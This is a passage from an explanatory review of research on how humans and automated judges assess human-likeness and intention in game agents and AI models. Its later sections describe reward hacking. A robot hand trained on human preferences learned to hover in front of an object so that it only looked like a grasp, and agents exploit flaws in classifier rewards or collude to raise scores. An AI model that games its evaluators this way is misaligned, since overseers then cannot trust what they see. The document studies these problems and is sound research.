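| Hybrid | 50 | 83% | 83–100% | 1.92 |
| New agent | 92 | 50% | 50–50% | 2.17 |

An agent passed if the 95% interval for the judges' median accuracy included 50%, the level expected from guessing. Only the new agent passed. It also passed every time the researchers repeated the analysis with random groups of 50 of its 92 judges.

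This rule is lenient, because the median can miss small differences when each judge sees only six pairs. If every judge had a 60% chance of being right about each pair, an agent assessed by 92 judges would pass about four times in five. The new agent's result was closer to guessing than the rule requires, since its interval did not extend above 50%. But all 92 judges watched the same six pairs, so other recordings of the agent might have been easier or harder to recognize.

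The judges' certainty was a poor indicator of their accuracy. The typical judge got half the answers about the new agent wrong, yet the judges were as sure of those answers as of their answers about the symbolic agent. Experience with games made no significant difference either. Milani and colleagues suggest this is because everyone knows what walking and running look like. They expect experience to matter more in a full game.

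### What the judges looked for

Two of the researchers sorted 395 of the judges' explanations by the cues they mentioned. The most common were how smoothly the character moved, whether it seemed to be heading for a goal, and how it responded to its surroundings. Judges generally found a character more human the more it showed each of these qualities. Some also mentioned collisions or their own way of playing, and others cited only a feeling.

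Judges mentioned mostly the same cues for the hybrid agent and the new one. Jerky movement helps judges identify an agent only if it moves more jerkily than a person, and the researchers had trained the new agent not to.

Judges also disagreed about what smooth movement meant. Those who identified more than 80% of the pairs correctly tended to call it human. The others more often thought it suggested a machine, apparently because they expected an AI to navigate perfectly. The two groups mentioned smoothness about equally often.

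Many of the less accurate judges had a harder task, so they did not necessarily have worse ideas about how people navigate. At least half of the judges who saw the hybrid agent got five or six pairs right, compared with at most a quarter of those who saw the new agent. A judge who associated smoothness with people would tend to do well with the jerky hybrid agent but could easily go wrong with the smoother new agent.

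Collisions were ambiguous too. One judge counted running into objects against a character. Another thought a player who bumped into a wall and then corrected course looked human, because people do this when distracted. The researchers had penalized the new agent for every collision, so its training discouraged a mistake that at least one judge considered human.

Some of the disagreement came from the question. Milani and colleagues wanted characters that move convincingly, not to trick players into thinking a person was in control, so their question was closer to character believability than to player believability. One judge took it literally and objected that a real person would be badly hurt by jumping down so far. But of the 53 explanations the researchers checked, only two clearly referred to real-world movement, 11 referred to how people play video games, and 40 could have meant either.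 The researchers suspect they steered judges toward games by first asking them about their gaming experience.

### Classifiers trained on recordings

Devlin and colleagues had run their own test, asking 60 employees of their company, Microsoft, which of two videos was more likely to show a human player. Half of them compared people with the hybrid agent and were right 84% of the time on average. The other half compared people with the symbolic agent and were right 77% of the time. Both groups also compared the two agents directly. The first group found the hybrid agent more human-like in 78% of cases, and the second group did in 62%.

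These results do not fit a single scale of human-likeness very well. The hybrid agent won the direct comparisons, yet judges were slightly better at telling it from a person (84% accuracy, against 77% for the other agent). That gap was only just significant (p = 0.046), and the two figures came from different judges and partly different videos. Devlin and colleagues suggest that the videos judges have already seen may affect how they judge later ones.

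Asking people to judge an agent after every round of its training takes far too long, so the researchers tried to automate the test with classifiers, programs that learn to sort examples into categories. They trained six classifiers on recordings labeled "human" or "agent". The classifiers differed in what input they received and how they processed it.

| Input | What the classifier received |
|---|---|
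| Positions | The character's coordinates, either moment by moment or as a sequence |
| Video | The game footage, either frame by frame or as a sequence |
| Route | One image of the character's path from above |
| "Bar code" | One image that shrinks each frame of the video to a single line |

Four people supplied the human recordings for training, and three others supplied the recordings for the final test. The test also used different saved versions of the agents, but they were still symbolic and hybrid agents like those used in training. The test therefore does not measure how well the classifiers would recognize an agent with a new design.

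The two classifiers that used positions were the most accurate, identifying 85% of the test recordings correctly. The one that used the route from above identified 58%. On pairs of a human and an agent, the classifiers' agreement with the judges was as high as their accuracy, because most judges had picked the real human in every such pair. For pairs of two agents, all six classifiers were poor at predicting which one people would find more human-like, and some tended to rank the agents' recordings in the opposite order to the judges.

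### Why recognizing agents differs from agreeing with people

The difference comes from what the classifiers learned to do. Training adjusts a classifier to reduce its loss, a number that measures its error. The loss for one recording is:

*L* = −[*y* ln *p* + (1 − *y*) ln(1 − *p*)]

Here *y* is 1 if a person was playing and 0 if an agent was, and *p* is the classifier's probability that a person was playing. If *p* is 0.9, the loss is about 0.11 for a recording of a person and about 2.30 for a recording of an agent.

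The formula does not account for how the recording looks to people. Both agents have the label 0, so training pushes the classifier's answer for both toward zero, even if judges find one much more human-like than the other. Training therefore does not encourage the classifier to rank the two agents as people would.

A classifier can also use differences that have nothing to do with human-likeness. In this experiment, the human players had to end each recording by hand, so they stood still for a moment at the end, and a classifier could have used that pause to recognize them. Devlin and colleagues therefore cut the last one to three seconds of the human videos.

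The classifiers that did best used exact coordinates, which the human judges never saw, so they can't have reached their answers in quite the same way. Even if they agree with the judges on one set of agents, they may disagree on another. A classifier meant to predict human opinions would have to learn from those opinions, or at least be checked against them whenever the agents change. The researchers had human judgments only for the test recordings, because they are expensive to collect.

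### Limiting an agent to pieces of human movement

*Learning Human-Like RL Agents Through Trajectory Optimization With Action Quantization* limits what an agent can do, whereas Milani and colleagues penalized particular faults. In its experiments, a simulated robot hand had to open a door, hammer a nail, twirl a pen or move a ball. Each task had 25 human demonstrations.

The method has three steps:

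1. The researchers cut the demonstrations into short overlapping chunks, each containing several consecutive actions. Chunks of nine actions gave the best results.
2. A neural network learns to summarize these chunks with a limited set of codes, called a codebook. From a code and the current situation, it can reconstruct a suitable chunk of movement.
3. The agent learns by reinforcement learning as usual, but chooses a code at each decision instead of a single action. The network turns the code into movement, and the agent chooses again when the chunk ends.

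The agent still tries to earn as much reward as possible, but it must use movements resembling those in the demonstrations. Most possible sequences of actions never occur in human play, so the codebook leaves them out. But the agent can combine human-like chunks in ways no person would.

The researchers applied this method to three learning algorithms, SAC, IQL and RLPD. Nineteen people then ranked the agents and the human players by choosing the more human-like of two videos.

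| Algorithm | Share of comparisons won by the ordinary agent | Share won by the agent limited to human chunks |
|---|---|---|
| SAC | 14% | 61% |
| IQL | 38% | 61% |
| RLPD | 38% | 71% |

SAC had the lowest score without the codebook, and it was the only one of the three that learned purely by trial and error, without human demonstrations.

Humans won 74% of their comparisons, only slightly more than the best agent, but both figures include many easy wins over clumsy agents. In a separate test that always paired an agent with a human, people picked the best agent only 39% of the time, so discrimination was about 22 points. If all 19 people judged this agent once on each task, they made 76 comparisons, and the 95% interval for the 39% runs from about 29% to 51%. That range is wide enough that the agent may have been nearly indistinguishable from a person or fairly easy to recognize.

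*Hierarchical Control in Multi-Agent Games* (2026) shows a similar gap between winning a comparison and seeming human. Fifteen people played against three kinds of agent, and nine chose the same one as the most human-like. In that agent, a language model made the plans and a program trained by reinforcement learning carried them out. Yet none of the three agents had an average human-likeness rating above the neutral point of the scale. Players mentioned adaptation to their style of play as a sign of a human, which a video of someone running to a target can't show.

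An agent can move like a human and still fail at its task. The codebook study also scored how closely each agent's movements matched the human demonstrations, where 0 is as close as a random agent and 1 is as close as people are to one another. On the hammering task, the IQL agent with the codebook scored 0.92 for the order of its actions but never succeeded. The ordinary RLPD agent always succeeded but scored only 0.37. Adding the codebook raised its score to 0.94 but cut its success rate to 56%.

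### A classifier for a war game

Świechowski and Ślęzak (2025), in *The Many Challenges of Human-Like Agents in Virtual Game Environments*, built a classifier for *Tactical Troops: Anthracite Shift*, a game in which two players take turns commanding small groups of soldiers. The classifier received a sequence of up to 250 recent game states. Each state included maps of obstacles and soldiers, and figures for both players such as damage done and grenades used.

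The classifier had an F1 score of 0.92. F1 combines precision and recall into one number between 0 and 1:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Of the players the classifier called human, 87% were human (precision 0.87), and it found 81% of the humans (recall 0.81). These figures give an F1 score of 0.84 for humans. The published 0.92 is the average of the F1 scores for humans and bots, so the score for bots must have been close to 1. Bots were easy to classify partly because only about 4% of the 93,195 recorded matches included a human.

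An earlier classifier for the same game scored 0.58. It used only 20 summary figures per match and was trained on only 800 matches, so some of the new classifier's improvement may come from training on more matches. In the new classifier, the figures contributed much more than the maps. A version without the maps scored 0.88, and one with only the maps scored 0.59.

All the bots in the study used the same method of play, so the classifier may have learned the habits of one kind of bot. Świechowski and Ślęzak describe a match in which a bot shot through its own soldier to kill the last enemy and win, something people rarely do. The classifier's inputs included damage to one's own side, so a bot that spared its own soldiers might be much harder for it to recognize, even if people noticed no difference. The study did not compare the classifier with human judges, so its score measures how well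 it identifies these bots, but may not measure how human they seem to people.

### Language models as judges

A language model can judge conversations without special training, because researchers can give it the same instructions they would give a person. In *Judging the Judges*, Rathi, Bergen and Jones (2025) did this with GPT-4o, a model from 2024, using transcripts of conversations in which a student had questioned either a person or a program. The original interrogators had been right 64% of the time. Students from the same group who only read the transcripts were right 60% of the time, which was not significantly less. GPT-4o was right 49% of the time.

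| Judge | Humans judged human | Programs judged human | Discrimination | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Live interrogators | 71% | 40% | 31 points | 64% |
| People reading transcripts | 73% | 47% | 26 points | 60% |
| GPT-4o | 92% | 75% | 17 points | 49% |

GPT-4o could tell some of the programs from people, with a discrimination of 17 points. Its accuracy was still about what guessing would give, because it answered "human" for 81% of the transcripts when about two-thirds of the conversations were with programs.

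GPT-4o gave reasons similar to people's but put more weight on a few obvious features of style. It was much more likely than the human judges to cite politeness or perfect grammar as a sign of AI, and an informal tone as a sign of a person. One of the programs it judged was GPT-4o itself, instructed to write informally and make spelling mistakes. GPT-4o called this program human 95% of the time, and human readers did so 84% of the time. Newer models have long overtaken GPT-4o, so these results don't show how well current models would judge.

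Newer models took part in a test without any human judges. Mitropolsky, Neumarker and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizing the Turing Test to Interactive Agents*, let one model judge whether it is talking to another copy of itself. For two models A and B, a copy of B questions a partner, which is equally likely to be a second copy of B or A pretending to be B. A passes if:

probability that B answers correctly ≤ 1/2 + *ε*

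Here *ε* is a small margin above guessing, which the researchers choose. They call this the Generalized Turing Test. Nine models released by spring 2026 played 2,160 of these games. The models that did well were broadly those at the top of established ability rankings.

Models that were good at imitation were not always good at judging. GPT-5.4 fooled the other models in 91% of its games as an imitator, but was right only 55% of the time as a judge. Gemini 3.1 Pro fooled the others in 73% of games and judged correctly 81% of the time.

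More questions helped the good judges. In one experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 recognized Gemini's imitation of it in 40% of games with one turn and 90% of games with at least three. Ministral 8B, a small model, did not get better at recognizing Gemini with more turns. An interactive test is therefore useful only if the judge knows what to ask, which human interrogators also struggle with.

The models often asked about style or identity, but many of their questions were about subjects such as mathematics, logic or science. When the researchers told the judges to ignore style and identity, most results between the three strongest models stayed about the same. The results changed most when Claude Opus 4.6 was the judge.

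This test also has to separate recognizing an agent from measuring how similar another agent is to it. Mitropolsky and colleagues give the example of an agent that asks its partner for a password known to all its copies. The agent could expose every imitator, even one identical to it in every other way. The researchers propose a version of the test in which the imitator can question a copy of the agent beforehand, so it could ask the copy for the password.

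This preparation improved some imitations and worsened others. Gemini's imitation of Claude had been easy to recognize and became nearly perfect, but its imitation of another model got worse. The researchers suspect that some imitators copied particular details too closely and produced a caricature.

### Training an agent against an automatic judge

Devlin and colleagues advise against using their classifiers to reward an agent during training. Such a reward would spare programmers from having to list what makes movement human-like, but a fixed classifier makes errors, and the agent can learn to exploit them. For example, if a classifier recognized people because they stood still at the end of a recording, an agent could raise its score by stopping before the end, without moving any more like a person up to that point.

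The same thing can happen with a reward model, which predicts human approval instead of who was playing. In a simple navigation task in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (2019), some reward models wrongly gave high scores for continuing up and to the right past the goal, so an agent trained on one of them would be rewarded for overshooting. The researchers reduced these errors by generating imaginary behavior that the model scored highly and asking for feedback on it before training the agent.

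Another approach is to keep retraining the judge as the agent improves. This is called adversarial imitation learning, and *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?* (2021) describes it as a loop:

1. The agent acts in the game or simulation, and the program stores what it did.
2. A classifier trains to tell the agent's behavior from recorded demonstrations.
3. The agent trains to earn reward for behavior that the classifier takes for a demonstration, and the loop starts again.

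One common formula for the reward is:

*r* = −ln(1 − *D*)

*D* is the classifier's estimate of the probability that an action came from the demonstrations. The reward is about 0.11 when *D* is 0.1, 0.69 when *D* is 0.5 and 2.30 when *D* is 0.9. The agent therefore earns the most reward for actions that the classifier wrongly rates as very likely to be the demonstrator's.

Retraining lets the classifier correct errors that the agent has begun to exploit, but the classifier can still learn the wrong differences between the agent and the demonstrations. Żołna, Reed and colleagues (2019), in *Task-Relevant Adversarial Imitation Learning*, found that image-based classifiers tended to learn visual details unrelated to the task. The reward then gave the agent little guidance on how to do the task, and the agent performed poorly. *Regularizing Adversarial Imitation Learning Using Causal Invariance*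 (2023) adds that the agent will try to produce whatever irrelevant features the classifier associates with the demonstrations.

A second problem appears when the agent starts to succeed. Its behavior becomes more like the demonstrations, but the classifier still has to label it "agent", because the label records who acted. Żołna, Saharia and colleagues (2020) showed in *Combating False Negatives in Adversarial Imitation Learning* that the classifier learns to score these successful attempts low, which significantly hinders the agent's learning.

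Świechowski and Ślęzak propose a slower version of the loop for game development. Programmers would improve their bots until the classifier misclassified them as human, then retrain the classifier on the improved bots. Mitropolsky and colleagues suggest that models might also learn through repeated rounds of imitation and judging, but have not tried it.

Some of these arrangements add another risk if both programs are learning. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) warns that programs with a shared incentive can learn to cooperate to raise their score without learning the task. In adversarial imitation learning, the classifier has the opposite incentive, since it does better when it catches the agent. But even if the classifier can no longer tell the agent from a person, it is judging only from the information it receives. People may still see a difference, so the agent needs a test with human judges whose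 answers were not used in its training.

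## How players read intelligence and intention into game characters

A player may find an enemy clever and think it is trying to do something, even when they know that software controls it. People also see intentions in much simpler things. Heider and Simmel (1944) showed this in *An Experimental Study of Apparent Behavior* with an animated film of two triangles and a disc.

### A film of moving shapes

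The film lasts about two and a half minutes and shows only the three shapes and a rectangle, part of which opens and closes like a door. The large triangle goes into the rectangle and closes the door. When the small triangle and the disc appear, the large triangle comes out and repeatedly strikes the small one, while the disc goes inside. The large triangle follows the disc in and keeps approaching it, and each time the disc moves suddenly to another corner. The small triangle then opens the door, the disc comes out, and the two of them shut the large triangle in. The large triangle eventually gets out and follows them twice around the rectangle. After the other two leave, it hits the walls until they break.

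Heider and Simmel asked 34 students to write down what happened in the film. Only one described it almost entirely in geometrical terms, and even she called the large triangle "he" near the end. The other 33 described the shapes as living beings, usually people, although two saw birds. Nineteen students told a connected story.

A second group of 36 was told to treat the shapes as people. Thirty-five described the large triangle as aggressive, bad-tempered or domineering, and 33 thought the disc went inside to hide or to get away from the fight. They agreed less about why the triangles fought. Half thought two men were fighting over a woman, while one student saw an angry mother punishing her children for coming home late.

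A third group of 44 saw the film in reverse. All but two still described human actions, but their stories varied much more. In this version, the small triangle and the disc move around the rectangle behind the large triangle. Four viewers thought the two were chasing the large triangle, and five thought it was leading them. The viewers who saw a chase had described the large triangle as a coward, for example, or as someone who had done wrong. One viewer who thought it was leading saw it as a businessman showing the others a house.

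Heider and Simmel concluded that viewers cannot identify a motive from a movement alone. A disc that enters a house might be hiding, looking for something or obeying an order. Viewers infer the motive from what happened before and after, and from what they already think of the characters.

The experiment did not measure whether the viewers were right. The shapes were pieces of cardboard with no motives, but the film's makers moved them a little between exposures, and viewers who agreed that the disc was hiding may have correctly understood the scene the makers had in mind. Players can likewise be right about what a designer wants an enemy to seem to be doing while being wrong about how the program works.

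Players also have more information than the people who watched the shapes. A character's behavior, voice, animation and appearance all affect their judgment, as does anything they have already heard about the software.

### Tougher enemies in Halo

In their 2002 talk *The Illusion of Intelligence*, Butcher and Griesemer explained to game designers and programmers how the studio Bungie made the enemies in its shooter *Halo*. In the talk's notes, they joked that they don't know how to make enemies intelligent, only how to make them appear so.

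Bungie invited 25 to 35 people to each playtest, none of whom had played the game before. They played for an hour and then filled in a questionnaire. Butcher and Griesemer compared the answers from a test with weak enemies and one with tough enemies.

| Players' answer | Weak enemies | Tough enemies |
|---|---|---|
| Too hard | 12% | 7% |
| About right | 52% | 92% |
| Too easy | 36% | 0% |
| Very intelligent | 8% | 43% |
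| Somewhat intelligent | 72% | 57% |
| Not intelligent | 20% | 0% |

The percentages are consistent with 25 players in the first test and 28 in the second. If those were the group sizes, two players found the weak enemies very intelligent and 12 found the tough ones very intelligent. A difference this large would rarely occur by chance (p = 0.005). Butcher and Griesemer do not say whether Bungie changed anything besides toughness between the tests.

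Toughness may have affected the answers in two ways. Players may assume that an enemy who is hard to kill must be clever. They also see more of what a tough enemy's program can do, because an enemy that dies immediately has no time to take cover, throw a grenade or retreat. In that case, the players who met tough enemies had better evidence about the same program. Bungie could have separated these explanations by making some enemies tough but removing their tactics.

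The players also missed behavior that was there. In *Halo*, small aliens called Grunts run away when the player kills their leader. At first nobody noticed, so the designers made every Grunt flee every time, screaming and waving its arms, and sometimes shouting that the leader was dead. They estimated that even then, fewer than a third of players made the connection. Early versions of the enemies paused briefly before recognizing the player, to give people a chance to attack first or retreat. Players thought the pause was a fault that made the enemies look stupid, so Bungie removed it.

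In *Cognitive Intervention and Reconciliation*, Lee and Heeter describe two terms from the researcher Noah Wardrip-Fruin that cover both kinds of mistake. The Eliza effect, named after the chat program, occurs when a character seems more complex than the system behind it. The Tale-Spin effect, named after an early storytelling program, is the reverse, where the system is more complex than it seems. The Grunts' reaction to their leader's death is an example of the Tale-Spin effect, because most players never discovered the rule behind it.

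### What the soldiers in F.E.A.R. said

The shooter *F.E.A.R.* shows the Eliza effect. Its enemy soldiers seemed to work together in complicated ways, partly because they talked about what they were doing. *Three States and a Plan* (Orkin, 2006) explains how the game produced this impression.

Each soldier had a planner, a program that searches for a series of actions to reach a goal. Every action has preconditions, which must hold before the character can perform it, and effects, which are the changes it makes. Suppose a soldier's goal is to kill the player. Attacking would achieve this, but its precondition is a loaded weapon. Reloading has that effect, so the planner puts it before attacking. Each action also has a numerical weight, and the planner searches for the series that reaches the goal with the lowest total weight.

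Designers could give characters the same goals but different actions. Orkin describes a soldier, an assassin and a rat that all have the goals of patrolling and killing the enemy. The soldier shoots, and the assassin jumps down from a wall and attacks with its fists. The rat has no way to attack, so its planner can't find a plan for killing the enemy, and it only patrols.

The planner also lets a character try something else when a plan fails. In one example, the player holds a door shut against a soldier. The soldier tries to open it, then kicks it, then dives through a window. The program records each failure and takes it into account in the next plan.

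A separate part of the program grouped nearby soldiers into squads. It could order a squad to do one of four things:

- take cover while one soldier keeps firing
- move to cover closer to the player, again with one soldier firing
- advance in single file, with each soldier covering the one in front
- search an area in pairs.

A soldier could ignore an order if another goal was more urgent, such as escaping a grenade.

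The soldiers therefore coordinated to some extent, but players saw more coordination than the program contained. For example, *F.E.A.R.* had no instructions for flanking (attacking an opponent from the side). If a wall blocked a soldier's way to new cover, the soldier took another route and might appear beside the player. When two soldiers did this on opposite sides, it looked like a planned attack from both directions.

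The spoken lines supported these interpretations. The last survivor of a squad would call for reinforcements, although the program could not send any. The player would soon meet more enemies further along the level and assume they had come in response. A soldier who stayed under fire because the program found no better position for him would shout "I've got nowhere to go!", which made him seem trapped rather than stupid.

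Orkin quotes a player who was impressed that the soldiers gave each other orders and "actually DO what they're told!" The soldiers did receive orders, but not through speech. The program decided what the squad would do and then chose lines of dialogue to match, so the soldiers would have moved the same way without the sound.

In a later chapter, *Combat Dialogue in FEAR*, Orkin summed up the approach as "If the AI didn't say it, it didn't happen." His evidence that it worked comes from reviews and forum posts, in which players often praised the squads. He does not compare players who heard the dialogue with players who did not, so we don't know how much it contributed.

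Comparing finished games cannot easily separate the effect of a character's presentation on believability from the effect of its behavior. In *What Do You Mean by Believable Characters?*, 161 students watched short videos of eight characters from four role-playing games and rated how believable each was. Characters from newer games and from games with better reviews seemed more believable. Newer games generally have better graphics and sound, but their characters may also do more. Four games are too few to show which difference mattered.

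### Adaptive AI that did not exist

Researchers can study the effect of expectations more cleanly by keeping the game the same and changing only what they tell the players. Denisova and Cairns did this in *The Placebo Effect in Digital Games* (2015), using *Don't Starve*, a game about collecting materials and surviving among monsters. Twenty-one students each played two 20-minute sessions. They were told that in one session an adaptive AI would adjust the game's world to the player's skill. In fact, the game generated both worlds at random.

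After each session, the players filled in a questionnaire about immersion (how absorbed they felt), scored from 31 to 155. Scores averaged 119.9 for the session with the supposed AI and 111.9 for the other, a significant difference (p = 0.011). The order of the sessions had no significant effect. The difference was larger among players who had not heard of adaptive AI before, but there were only five of them.

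The players also described what the AI had done. One thought it had put them in a safer place and supplied what they needed. Another complained that it sent monsters before the player had learned to find their way around. A third did not follow a spider that ran away on the first night. When three spiders attacked on the second night, the player concluded that the game had changed its tactics in response. Eleven players found the "adaptive" session harder and ten found it easier.

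Every player was surprised to learn that the game did not adapt, although two had doubted that it could. Random worlds always differ in some way, and adaptation gave the players a ready explanation for any difference they noticed.

Players in this experiment knew that the researchers expected a difference between the sessions, and may have looked for one or tried to give the desired answer. Denisova and Cairns therefore ran a second experiment with 40 new players, who each played only one main session. The half who heard about the adaptive AI beforehand averaged 124.2 for immersion, compared with 116.0 for the half who did not (p = 0.019).

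The two groups also disagreed about whether the game changed when players were doing too well or too badly. On a scale from 1 to 5, players who expected adaptation rated this 3.2 on average, and the others rated it 1.9. The lower rating was closer to the truth, but the players who gave it had no better evidence, since both groups had played the same kind of random game.

Denisova and Cairns (2019), in *Player Experience and Deceptive Expectations of Difficulty Adaptation in Digital Games*, tested whether the same claim would have any effect if it were true, which the experiments above did not. They used a simple shooter and 120 players. For half of the players, a countdown clock ran faster or slower depending on how well they were playing. Within each half, a third of the players were told nothing about this, a third were told that the clock adapted, and a third were told exactly how.

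Real adaptation increased immersion, and so did telling players that the game adapted, whether or not it did. The effect of real adaptation was about twice as large by the researchers' measure (0.164 compared with 0.082). The two effects added together, with no sign that either depended on the other (p = 0.879). In a second experiment, with 60 players and a different game, the effect of being told about adaptation lasted through longer sessions.

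The information also affected how well people played. Those who heard only that the clock adapted scored 408 points on average, compared with 336 for those who heard nothing. Some players who knew how the clock worked said they had tried to gain extra time by scoring more. A false belief about a game can therefore change how a player behaves, which changes the events the player later judges.

### Teammates and blame

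Beliefs about who controls a teammate can have a similar effect. In *Are artificial team mates scapegoats in computer games* (2011), 16 people played versions of a team game with a human or a program, and were sometimes wrong about which. Their beliefs affected how they assigned credit and blame, and led them to misjudge their teammates' skill. The study was qualitative, so it does not establish how large these effects are among players in general.

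Players may also be wrong about how they treat their teammates. In *Protecting artificial team mates more seems like less*, 32 people played a cooperative game twice, once with a program and once with a teammate they presumed was human. They could protect a teammate by yelling at an enemy to attract its fire. Most said they had done this more for the presumed human, but the game's records showed the opposite.

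This is a reason for caution about studies that rely on questionnaires. Even though the players were describing their own actions, which they should have known best, their answers matched what they might have expected of themselves more closely than what they actually did.

Wehbe, then a doctoral student at the University of Waterloo, also used deception to study how players were affected by their beliefs about whether their teammates were human. Players cared about this even though they could not always tell, and her interviews suggest that believing they were playing with people could make the experience better.

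### A good score and a good partner

In *Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi*, Siu, Peña and colleagues (2021) compared two programs as partners in a cooperative card game. The players did not know which program they were playing with, so any preference for one had to come from how it behaved.

The card game Hanabi depends heavily on reading intentions. Players see their teammates' cards but not their own. They can spend a limited number of tokens to give each other clues, as TechTalks' *Reinforcement learning frustrates humans in teamplay, MIT study finds* (2021) explains. A clue such as "these two cards are red" is often useful only if the other player works out why a partner would give it at that moment.

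One partner, SmartBot, followed rules that people had written. The other, Other-Play, had learned through reinforcement learning. OpenGov Asia reports that Other-Play had earlier achieved the highest recorded Hanabi score between two AI players that had never played together, and that 29 people took part in the human test.

Siu and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between people's scores with the two partners. But people clearly preferred SmartBot on nearly every opinion measure and generally viewed the learned program negatively. A test with 29 people could miss a modest difference in scores, so the result doesn't prove the programs were equally effective. Still, the study shows that a program can be excellent with other programs and seem like a poor partner to people.

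One possible reason is that people found SmartBot's clues easier to understand, because its rules came from people who knew how to play. The scores alone would not show this if players worked around confusing clues.

In a larger study, *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates*, Siu, Peña and colleagues (2025) looked for features of a program that predict whether people will like it. They first measured various Hanabi programs without human players, then had 241 people play with them. Three measures predicted people's preferences better than the team's final score did: how varied the program's actions were, how well it worked with other programs, and a measure from game theory called strategic dominance. These are correlations, so changing one of these features would not necessarily make a program more popular.

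Hingston and Soni ran a similar comparison with opponents. The players who had more fun against bots trained on human play than against scripted ones also found the trained bots more human-like. This does not prove that the trained bots were more fun because they seemed human, since the two kinds of bot may also have differed in difficulty or predictability.

People preferred the learned program here but the rule-based one in Hanabi, perhaps because Soni and Hingston's bots had learned from people, while Other-Play had learned through reward. People may care less about whether a program learns than about whether its behavior makes sense to them. They also need different things from opponents and partners, because a surprising opponent can be more interesting, but a partner who gives surprising clues can be useless.

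### When reading in goals predicts well

Thinking in terms of goals can help players predict a character's behavior, even though they sometimes get the goals wrong. The philosopher Daniel Dennett defended this method, which he called the intentional stance. An observer treats something as if it had beliefs and goals, works out what it should do to reach those goals, and expects it to do that. In one of Dennett's examples, someone who knows nothing about a chess computer's program can often predict its next move by assuming that it wants to win and looking for the best move.

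Heider and Simmel similarly argued that viewers see motives in movement because a motive connects many separate movements to something that stays the same. A viewer who thinks the large triangle wants to catch the disc can make sense of each approach and expect the next one.

The same approach works well with a soldier in *F.E.A.R.* A player who assumes the soldier wants to reach and kill them will expect him to look for another way in when they block the door. This prediction succeeds in a new situation because the planner stores a goal and searches for ways to achieve it. The player doesn't need to know about preconditions or costs.

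But the same player would be wrong to expect fewer enemies after killing a soldier before he could call for help. The next enemies would be there anyway, because calls have no effect on them. Until then, the mistaken belief that calls bring reinforcements would have explained everything the player saw.

A character may seem to have a goal only as long as the player behaves as the designers expected. Lee and Heeter give the example of a pizza shop owner in *Grand Theft Auto: San Andreas*. As long as the player orders and pays, the owner behaves like someone who wants to run a shop. If the player attacks him or steals the money, he does not react reasonably. Players can use the apparent goal to predict his behavior during a sale but not during a robbery, because the program contains a routine for selling pizza but nothing that represents an interest in keeping the shop.

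In *Don't Starve*, the players' explanations failed in another way, because they fit every outcome and so gave no reason to expect one over another. The players used the imaginary AI to explain what happened whether food was plentiful or scarce, and whether monsters attacked or stayed away. They could have tested these explanations by writing down, before exploring a new area, what the AI would put there.

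Assuming that a player has a goal can help predict its behavior but may reveal little about who or what the player is. Assuming that Deep Blue wanted to win could help Kasparov predict its moves, but it could not settle his suspicion that a person was choosing them, because the assumption would have worked equally well for a program or a person.

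## When a trained agent only appears to do the intended task

If a player misreads a character's goal, the worst result is usually a lost game. Misreadings matter more when researchers train an agent on people's judgments, because the agent learns to do whatever looks right to those people.

### Training from comparisons

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, trained agents this way in Atari games and simulated robotics. They wanted a method for tasks that people can recognize but can't easily demonstrate or write a scoring formula for, such as a backflip by a simulated robot. It has four steps:

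1. The agent acts, and the program records what it does.
2. A person watches two clips of one to two seconds each and chooses the better one. They can also call the clips equally good or skip the pair.
3. A reward model, here a neural network that scores each moment of a clip, adjusts its scores to predict people's choices.
4. The agent trains by reinforcement learning to earn as much of this predicted reward as it can.

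People keep comparing the agent's new behavior while it trains. Christiano and colleagues found that this stops the agent from exploiting weaknesses in the reward model. These comparisons do not correct mistakes that people keep making when they judge the behavior.

The reward model predicts a choice between clips A and B with this formula:

P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)))

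Here r is the predicted reward summed over the whole clip. Suppose r(A) is 2 and r(B) is 1. Then exp(2) is about 7.39 and exp(1) is about 2.72, so the predicted chance that a person prefers A is 7.39 / 10.11, or 73%. If people keep choosing B, training lowers r(A) relative to r(B). Only the difference between the scores matters, so scores of 12 and 11 would also give 73%. Christiano and colleagues also assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, which lowers the prediction to 71%.

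The simulated robot learned its backflip from about 900 comparisons, which took a person less than an hour to make, according to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017). The robot practiced for the equivalent of about 70 hours in that time. The researchers also spent two hours writing a reward formula by hand and got a less elegant flip.

A backflip suits this method because a robot that appears to do one has almost certainly done it, but other tasks can look finished when they are not.

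### The robot hand that seemed to grasp

In another of these experiments, a simulated robot was supposed to grasp an object. It learned to place its hand between the camera and the object, so that the hand only appeared to be holding the object. The people comparing the clips saw a flat picture from a single angle and could not judge how far the hand was from the object. OpenAI solved the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which made depth easier to estimate.

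Training makes the agent repeat whatever earned a high predicted reward, and putting the hand in the right place on the screen earned one. OpenAI describes such behavior as tricking the evaluators, but training can produce it without any intent to deceive.

### Two policies that look the same

A policy is the rule an agent uses to choose its actions. Suppose a robot hand could learn either of two policies, and the judges watch it through a single camera.

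| Policy | Attempts that look like a grasp | Attempts that really hold the object |
|---|---|---|
| Grasp the object | 70% | 70% |
| Hover in front of it | 95% | 0% |

The judges prefer any clip that looks like a grasp to one that shows a miss, so the reward model learns to give, say, 2 points to an apparent grasp and 0 to a visible miss. If grasping attempts look successful 70% of the time and hovering looks like a grasp 95% of the time, grasping earns an average of 0.7 × 2 = 1.4 points per attempt and hovering earns 0.95 × 2 = 1.9. Training therefore favors hovering, although the agent never holds the object when it hovers.

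More comparisons would not help, and would only bring the scores for a real grasp and an identical-looking hover closer together. A judge who can't see a difference can only call the clips equal or guess. In the formula, a 50% chance of preferring either clip means that r(A) equals r(B), so the reward model fits these answers best by giving both clips the same score.

Warning the judges would not solve the problem either. If they learned that many apparent grasps were fake, they might value every apparent grasp at 1 point instead of 2. Real grasps would lose as much value as fake ones, and hovering would still earn more than grasping (0.95 points versus 0.7). The white lines worked because they made real and fake grasps look different.

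In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) proved a general version of this argument. They assumed that judges see only part of what happens and fill in the rest from their beliefs. With unlimited comparisons, training then favors the policy whose visible results look best under those beliefs. Judges who knew exactly which policy was running and reasoned perfectly would avoid the error, but Lang and colleagues call this case unrealistic.

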